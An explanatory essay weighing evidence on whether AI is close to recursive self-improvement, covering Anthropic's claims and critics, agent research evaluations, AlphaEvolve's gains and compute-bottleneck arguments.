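Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who says that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The article also reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days earlier.

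Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to want independent data, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong, and the company published most of the important caveats itself. Giansiracusa's objection is stronger because it identifies a mismatch between the volume of code and the progress of research, but it doesn't address the tests of judgement or the weak-supervision project.

Anthropic anticipates a stronger objection, that people still choose what to research and that this is the part of the work that matters most. It answers that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says Claude is already good at this. Even if Claude never learned to choose good directions, people could spend most of their time choosing them,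 which is only a few per cent of the work, and leave the rest to Claude.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that fast progress is impossible without AI that has original ideas. If choosing directions were 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speed-up, enough to fit more than a year and a half of progress into a month. But with people doing a fixed 5%, the pace would rise to a limit and stay there, so this arrangement doesn't imply the "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic says it does. People's share of the work might also grow, because they would have 20 times as many results to judge.

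The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader case against a takeoff in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development and expects at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks recursive self-improvement also requires that each improvement lead to a bigger one, and that the loop keep running without losing efficiency. He expects three kinds of friction to prevent this, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

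First, agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs, but it never changed his job. Second, thousands of copies of similar models will tend to produce the same ideas, and people will run out of useful tasks to give them. A researcher can direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Third, people will still decide who gets the computing budget, though Lambert considers this a minor obstacle.

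The second friction is the most relevant to a takeoff because duplicated effort lowers λ in the growth equation. If it halved λ from the earlier illustrative value of 0.6, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Lambert identifies this friction but doesn't measure it.

Self-improvement can also accelerate despite losses, contrary to his claim. In the earlier example, where the strengths of the loops added up to 1.2, the effect of efficiency on research labour could lose almost a third of its strength before the total fell to 1. The argument therefore depends on how large the losses are.

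Anthropic and Lambert also disagree less than their titles suggest. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that Lambert's definition of recursive self-improvement requires faster-than-exponential growth, while Anthropic's requires full autonomy. Anthropic considers it likely that people will set directions and AI will do most of the remaining work, which resembles what Lambert expects for the next few years. They disagree about whether AI will later choose the directions too.

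### Two research projects that agents failed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They used papers that two groups of researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent, which had to write its own paper, and a researcher from each group then graded the agent's paper like any other submission. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agents couldn't look up the answers and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

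One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data analysed by a type of model that works on tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money to rent chips, and web access.

The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators in advance, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

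Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, responded unimaginatively when an experiment's design was poor, didn't abandon failing approaches, managed their resources badly and lost track of instructions. Their first ideas were reasonable and similar to those the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist.

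The agents also had AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

To check whether the model or its software caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's own agent program. This agent made most of the same mistakes. It did find a realistic dataset to test its ideas on, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

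Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The software bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence, and they released the reviews and records so that others could check their interpretation. These problems could more easily explain a borderline rejection than scores as low as 1 and 2.

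Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress depends on this kind of research, which is a larger uncertainty. A conference paper has to contain something new that interests experts, while an AI company needs changes that improve its next model and can often measure whether they do.

### Choosing between ideas

Two other tests examine research taste more closely. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

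They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model's result could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably, and most of them were hard to distinguish from chance. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance. But nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded, so a model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong.

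Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged taste by results instead in *TasteVal*. They designed eight AI research problems, such as choosing the best training text from a large collection. The model or person being tested decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts and compared how much computing time that expert and the model needed to reach the same score.

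The human experts needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

Scoring may partly explain the difference between these successes and the failed papers. In TasteVal, researchers could see a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the results of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. Kirgis and colleagues list other experiments in which agents beat people, including one that improved the training of a small language model. These also had automatic scores, as did the searches for better algorithms by Google's AlphaEvolve.

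Some AI-written papers have also passed peer review. One of three that the company Sakana submitted to a conference workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a company can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

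### What a failure shows about the trend

The failed papers show that today's loop still needs people to recognise when an approach isn't working and to think of another. By Amdahl's law, this limits how much AI can currently speed up research. Anthropic doesn't claim that AI already does AI research on its own, a claim this result would refute. The result is much weaker evidence that no intelligence explosion is near, because a test at one point in time doesn't measure how quickly an ability is improving.

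TasteVal includes 20 models released since 2023, enough to show trends in both efficiency and quality. The models' efficiency, measured by how little computing time they needed to match the experts, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The first trend matters most to a company whose researchers are waiting for chips, while the second is more relevant to whether AI will find ideas that people would miss. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model examine 540 of the AI agents' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Lambert and Kirgis and colleagues might see this as support for their views, but the human experts produced no such component either. On these problems, people also did well mostly by combining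 and adapting known methods, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that most progress is incremental.

The argument from failure would need evidence for two more claims to show that an explosion is not near: that the missing abilities are improving slowly, and that AI companies can't make rapid progress while people supply those abilities. Researchers could measure how fast the abilities are improving by repeating shadow evaluations on new unpublished papers with each generation of models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

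If the AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, companies could use their verdicts to train agents in the research skills they lack. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### How much each new model has to add

The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for a self-sustaining acceleration, and their estimate that AI has so far managed about 9%, both refer to the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. The threshold comes from multiplying three quantities:

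return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the ratio is about 1. For the third, they estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

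For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must lead to at least a doubling of research effort, which then produces the next doubling of efficiency. Effort therefore has to double for every 4.5 points on the index, or rise by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

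The 9% estimate comes from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no help at the time of the earlier model and made them four times as productive by the time of the later one, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold.

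They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If AI made research less than twice as fast, as Anthropic's Risk Report suggests, the same calculation gives less than 4.5% per point, so AI progress was probably not yet accelerating on its own, on average, over that period.

The average could hide a recent increase, though. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first 8 points and then from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the next 8. The average would still be 9% per point, but the later points would have added 13% each. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which they take as a sign that the effect is growing.

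The threshold is also uncertain. Each point would need to add only about 11% if the return to research were 1.39, the value that Chan and colleagues used to calculate a tenfold speed-up, and about 19% if it were 0.8.

The calculation also leaves out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn add. In their tests since December 2025, improvements in taste have doubled the value of experiment compute with every 4.6-point rise in the index. If that rate held at a leading company and AI directed all its research, they find that the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for how much model improvements add to research labour. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. These findings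 depend on a trend seen in problems that fit on one chip continuing at thousands of times the scale.

### Disagreements among researchers, and the missing data

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Among the others, most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

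Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought producing ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be the hard part. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

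These views may reflect where people work as well as what they know. Company researchers see new models first and discuss self-improvement often, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. Academics said that their colleagues reward scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion could harm their reputations. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part.

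When asked what evidence would change their minds, people most often named better coding, including the ability to work on longer tasks. AI has since improved greatly at both, but this progress is mostly in carrying out ideas. The same is true of a milestone OpenAI announced in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company now has an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

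Companies could publish more useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, want a breakdown of research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company and what share of technical advances AI produces. That share would be better evidence of research progress than the share of code AI writes. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months, but not the starting share, so outsiders can't tell how large it is now.

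They also suggest experiments. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress. Asking managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper. To measure the effect of better models directly, a company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. If the two models were one point apart on the index, the teams with the newer one would need to be about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. A difference that small would be hard to detect, so the company would get a clearer answer by comparing models several points apart and measuring productivity by improvements in the AI it trains rather than by lines of code.

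## AlphaEvolve: gains in Google's software and chips described as self-improvement

AI agents tend to do best on research problems where a program can score every attempt. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for such problems. Its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported that the system had improved Google's data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Some people took this as the start of recursive self-improvement, while others replied that it had shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. The 1% is real progress on algorithms, but it doesn't show whether such gains build on one another.

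### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator, code that runs any version of the program and scores it. The system then picks an earlier version from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and asks Gemini to propose changes. It applies the changes, runs the evaluator, stores the new version with its score, and starts again (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

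A fast Gemini model produces most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable one contributes occasional better ideas. The system runs easy tests on new versions first, so it wastes little computing on bad ones. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a search that only refines its current best program can miss very different solutions. One of the results below took 15 successive mutations. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, and also when they used only a small language model.

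The evaluator checks Gemini's suggestions, so a wrong one wastes some computing time but isn't kept. Relying on an evaluator also limits the system to problems that a computer can score, and people still choose the problem and decide what counts as better.

### Five results, sorted by mechanism

Training a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A kernel is a small program that does one such operation on a chip. Large matrices don't fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes in one important kernel. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's training took 1% less time. The search took days, while engineers had needed months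 for similar work.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. The new rule favours machines on which a job would use similar shares of the free memory and free processing power. Google measured the effect across all its data centres and found that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

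In a third result, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a transformer computes which parts of its input matter to each other. For one widely used model, the kernel became 32% faster and the steps just before and after it became 15% faster. Both speedups were for answering users' requests rather than for training the model.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. Google Cloud later told customers that AlphaEvolve had "accelerated the design" of the next TPUs. But Novikov and colleagues report that other software, used later in the design process, independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would therefore probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

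AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required.

| Result | Mechanism | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel 23% faster | Algorithms | Cheaper training runs |
| 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Algorithms, in a broad sense | More usable compute from the same chips |
| Attention kernel 32% faster | Algorithms | Cheaper use of finished models |
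| Simpler TPU circuit | Hardware design | Little, since other tools found it too |
| 48 multiplications instead of 49 | None directly | A mathematical result |

In the software loop, the training kernel helps Google train a better model, and the attention kernel helps it run more copies of a model. None of the five results uses the data mechanism, but Novikov and colleagues suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which would use that mechanism.

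### From five results to one loop

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days it had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Google's Spanner database now writes 20% less data to storage for each request. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

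In the same update, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described a circuit that AlphaEvolve had proposed as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Antoine Tardif, an AI writer and self-described futurist, had already called AlphaEvolve a "Groundbreaking Step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in an article. VentureBeat wrote that the system had "improved the very systems that power itself".

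The website Live in the Future described a loop in which Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, AlphaEvolve made Gemini faster, and a faster Gemini makes AlphaEvolve faster. It called this "the first production-verified AI self-improvement loop". This confuses training speed with the speed of the finished model. The tiling rule made Gemini faster to train. If a 100-day training run ends a day early, the result is the same model, and AlphaEvolve works no better with it. The next model improves only if Google uses the saved time for more training or experiments. The attention result did make a model run faster, but Novikov and colleagues don't say that AlphaEvolve used that model.

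There is better evidence for another link in the chain, that AlphaEvolve does better when its underlying model is better. So a loop does exist, in which AlphaEvolve makes training more efficient, this leads to a better Gemini, and a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, but it was very weak in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it triples every year, as one of them suggests, a 1% saving is worth about three days of ordinary progress.

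Live in the Future then played down its own claim, saying that a 1% reduction doesn't make AlphaEvolve fundamentally more capable with each cycle. Novikov and colleagues had already called the gains "moderate" and said that one cycle took "on the order of months".

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the hype, and to Tardif's headline most of all. He was impressed by the practical gains at Google, including the 1%, but complained that AlphaEvolve can work on only a narrow range of problems. That limitation has more bearing on a takeoff than the size of AlphaEvolve's first gain.

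### Why the kernel could save only about 5%

The two published figures for the kernel reveal how much of Gemini's training it took up. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, so it saves 19%. If that saving equals 1% of all training time, the kernel's original share was

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

or about 5%. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share is about 4%.) The estimate is rough, because the 23% is an average over many matrix shapes and some shapes may come up more often in training than others.

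By Amdahl's law, even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Further 23% speed-ups would also save less each time, with the second saving about 0.8% of the original training time and the third about 0.7%.

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe follow the same pattern. If the compute costs of two necessary processes add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies like this:

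1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes use equal resources at first and AI makes only the second 10 times as efficient, overall efficiency (A) rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement in the second process's efficiency (A₂) brings the total gain to 1.98-fold, and no further improvement can take it past 2. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals the second process's share of the resources used, which falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%. For the Gemini kernel this share started at about 5%, so the self-improvement loop through that kernel was weak from the beginning.

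The possible gains from speeding up a kernel are also low, because the chip limits how much arithmetic it can do per second. If the original Gemini kernel used half of the chip's capacity, optimizing it could have cut training time by at most about 2.7%, and AlphaEvolve's first attempt would already have achieved more than a third of that. Similarly, a scheduler can't recover more computing power than is being wasted.

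An observer who measured only the fast part of a growth spurt might mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Why 1% is also a poor argument against a takeoff

The size of a first gain doesn't show how large later ones will be. Suppose one system's first improvement raises its efficiency by 1%, and each later improvement is 1.2 times as large as the one before. Another system starts with a 20% improvement, but each later one is half as large as the one before. The second system levels off at about 1.46 times its original efficiency. The first overtakes it in the twelfth round, and after 20 rounds it is 5.6 times as efficient as when it began.

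Training as a whole can also speed up by more than improving one kernel allows. If AI made every part of Gemini's training 23% faster, the whole run would be 23% faster. AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time for a kernel from months to days, which makes it practical to optimize components that were once too minor to bother with.

Better models may only recently have begun to produce better searches. FunSearch, the system that DeepMind announced in 2023 and later developed into AlphaEvolve, could change only one short function at a time. It needed millions of proposals from a language model and, according to Novikov and colleagues, gained nothing from larger models. Without that gain, this loop could not have worked. AlphaEvolve changes hundreds of lines of code, needs only thousands of proposals, and improves as the model does. Davis found the drop from millions to thousands remarkable and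 wanted to know how DeepMind had achieved it.

Some improvements are not close to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that certain algorithms have become orders of magnitude more efficient and may continue to improve. Much of the 700-fold saving since GPT-2 came from changes that let a model learn more from each operation, and chip speed doesn't limit those changes. Klarna's result also shows that a larger gain is possible on a single model, although DeepMind doesn't say how well Klarna had tuned the model beforehand.

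However, improvements of this kind are harder to score. A computer can time a kernel in moments, but it has to train a model to judge a new network design. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, so a search through thousands of candidates would need hundreds of thousands of hours. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help less with network designs than with tasks that take little computing to check. This makes AlphaEvolve's 2025 results strong evidence about kernels but weak evidence about the algorithmic progress that could bring the largest gains.

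### The matrix-multiplication exponent

AI's most famous results on matrix multiplication have very little to do with the kernel. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, which is 8 for 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks that behave like the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and each block can be cut up again. A fast method for small matrices therefore also works for large ones, as the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained to Quanta Magazine (2024). With Strassen's method, doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^2.81.

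Applied twice, Strassen's method multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48, which lowers the power at which the work grows with matrix size to about 2.79. Davis pointed out that other methods had already reached 2.37, though nobody could use them in practice. He also noted that one multiplication of complex numbers, which AlphaEvolve's method uses, takes three ordinary ones. For matrices of ordinary numbers, AlphaEvolve's method could therefore need more work than Strassen's.

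The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach for very large matrices. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to help lower the best known value, though it remained about 2.371. OpenAI's models then proved in October that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and in November that it can't be lower. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI formalised the exact value in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

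The exponent 2.25 describes only how the work grows with matrix size and ignores any constant factor, so it doesn't show that AI has made the main operation in its own training much faster. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^2.25 is a thousandth of n³, but a method that takes K × n^2.25 multiplications beats the ordinary method only when n is greater than K^(4/3). That threshold is 10,000 rows if K is 1,000 and 100 million rows if K is a million. The matrices in language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

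OpenAI's October proof didn't even supply a method to run. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes it as non-constructive, with "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given an explicit algorithm that reaches the same exponent, but Maier concludes that the discovery of the exact value would not change practical computing. Even much older fast methods struggle to beat the conventional one in everyday use, according to Weinstein (2026), in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?*

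For the kernel improvement, by contrast, AlphaEvolve kept the number of multiplications the same and saved time by arranging them better on the chip. This proved nothing about large matrices, but it made Gemini cheaper to train.

The November theorem is no obstacle to a takeoff either, because it leaves room for much faster methods. It proves that multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows requires at least 500 million multiplications, while the ordinary method uses a trillion. Researchers can also design networks that need fewer or smaller matrix multiplications. Both proofs are evidence about automated researchers, because they show that AI can make major advances on a question that people had worked on for more than 50 years. Like results in a mathematics contest, they strengthen the case for the software loop only if AI research involves similar work.

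### What a compounding loop would look like

Wen (2026) writes in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. Some systems have become better at producing their own later updates, but only in limited settings, and Wen finds no reliable acceleration so far.

In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the lab's researchers design networks, choose settings, generate training data and fix errors. These uses go well beyond tuning kernels and cover both the data and algorithm mechanisms. Google had also released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. But they were variants that balanced speed and depth differently,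 so the pace doesn't show that each one helped to make the next.

Evidence of a real algorithmic loop would be a series of gains in which each made the next larger or quicker, without growth in staff or computing power. Google could test for this by holding both fixed for several rounds. In each round, AI would search for ways to make training more efficient, Google would use the results to train a new model, and that model would run the next search. Google would also need to train a comparison model without the AI's improvements and have it run the same search, to measure how much the improvements helped. Using smaller models would make the test affordable, though a difference as small as 1% might be hard to detect.

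Gains of 1%, 1.2% and 1.4% in rounds of equal length would suggest acceleration, as would gains of 1% that took six months, then five, then four. Repeated improvements to the Gemini kernel would produce shrinking gains, such as 1%, 0.8% and 0.7%, as the kernel's share of training time fell. Google would also have to publish the human effort, failed attempts and computing behind each gain, as Davis requested in 2025, because a larger gain from a much larger search would not show acceleration. A rise over a few rounds could also be temporary, so the rounds would have to continue after AI had exhausted the gains from the components that are easiest to score.

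## The argument that research would run out of computing power

AlphaEvolve uses computing time to score every program, and most AI research needs computing power in a similar way. A common argument against a fast takeoff is that AI companies won't be able to get enough chips, electricity or money. The shortages are real. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would need an even faster build-out and "dramatic economic changes".

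These facts limit how fast the number of chips can grow. But the argument for a software-driven takeoff already assumes that the number stays fixed, and is about what better algorithms could do with the chips a company has. Anyone objecting to it has to show that research on existing chips would stall.

### Four uses of compute

A leading AI company uses compute to train the final version of each model, run experiments, run automated researchers and serve customers. Claims about compute shortages often concern only one of these uses.

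| Use | Claim about a shortage | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | There won't be enough new chips or power for ever larger models | The size of each new model's training run |
| Experiments | New ideas need testing, and tests need compute | How many ideas researchers can try, and at what scale |
| Automated researchers | There won't be enough chips to run millions of them | The size of the automated workforce |
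| Serving customers | Demand will leave too little compute for research | The revenue that pays for the other three uses |

Most claims about chip factories and power stations concern final training runs. If they are right, AI progress would slow at first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. If training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, so today's AI probably couldn't make up the difference. A chip shortage before AI can do most of the research is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show what would happen afterwards.

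A new model doesn't always need a larger final training run than the last one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. But the company's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 is not an example of progress on a fixed supply of chips.

Automated researchers would compete with customers for the same machines. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if it gave them all of its inference compute. If half of that compute still served customers, the company could run the equivalent of 10 million.

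Better algorithms can offset a shortage of computing power by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. Tadepalli estimates from recent data that the compute a model needs for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. This gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of staff (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), just above the 1 needed for acceleration. In Tadepalli's central estimate, the share of research tasks that AI can do has also grown more than fast enough for a software intelligence explosion. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges.

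Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even in the simulations where both conditions hold.

### How much goes to experiments

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from news reports and estimated training costs for its released models. Of the $5 billion spent on research and development, about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

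Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the arithmetic each run needed, typical chip rental prices and typical rates of chip use. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

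The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of it comes from one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

A company couldn't solve a shortage of compute for experiments by skipping its final training runs. If OpenAI had skipped them in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else.

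Each automated researcher might also get very little compute. If 3,000 people had shared the remaining $4.5 billion, each would have had $1.5 million a year to spend on experiments, while 20 million automated researchers would have had $225 each. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, but even if all of it went to experiments, 20 million automated researchers would have only $2,500 each. The best version of the compute argument is that researchers with so little to spend would mostly be waiting for results.

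### When extra researchers stop helping

How much they could achieve depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are gross substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are gross complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

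A standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, turns this into a prediction. Let K be experiment compute and L research labour, in units that make both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, effective research effort is

F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(KL). When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows, leaving only the compute term. With compute fixed at 1, effort therefore can't exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level.

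| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

Small differences in σ have large effects when the workforce grows this much. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a value of about 0.83 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Tadepalli notes that economic models of AI usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. In the formula above, those values would limit the speedup to between two- and four-fold. But they come from studies of how machines and workers replace each other in the wider economy, which are weak evidence about how well AI researchers can replace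 experiments.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, and using that share as the weight lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.8 from 16 to 5.

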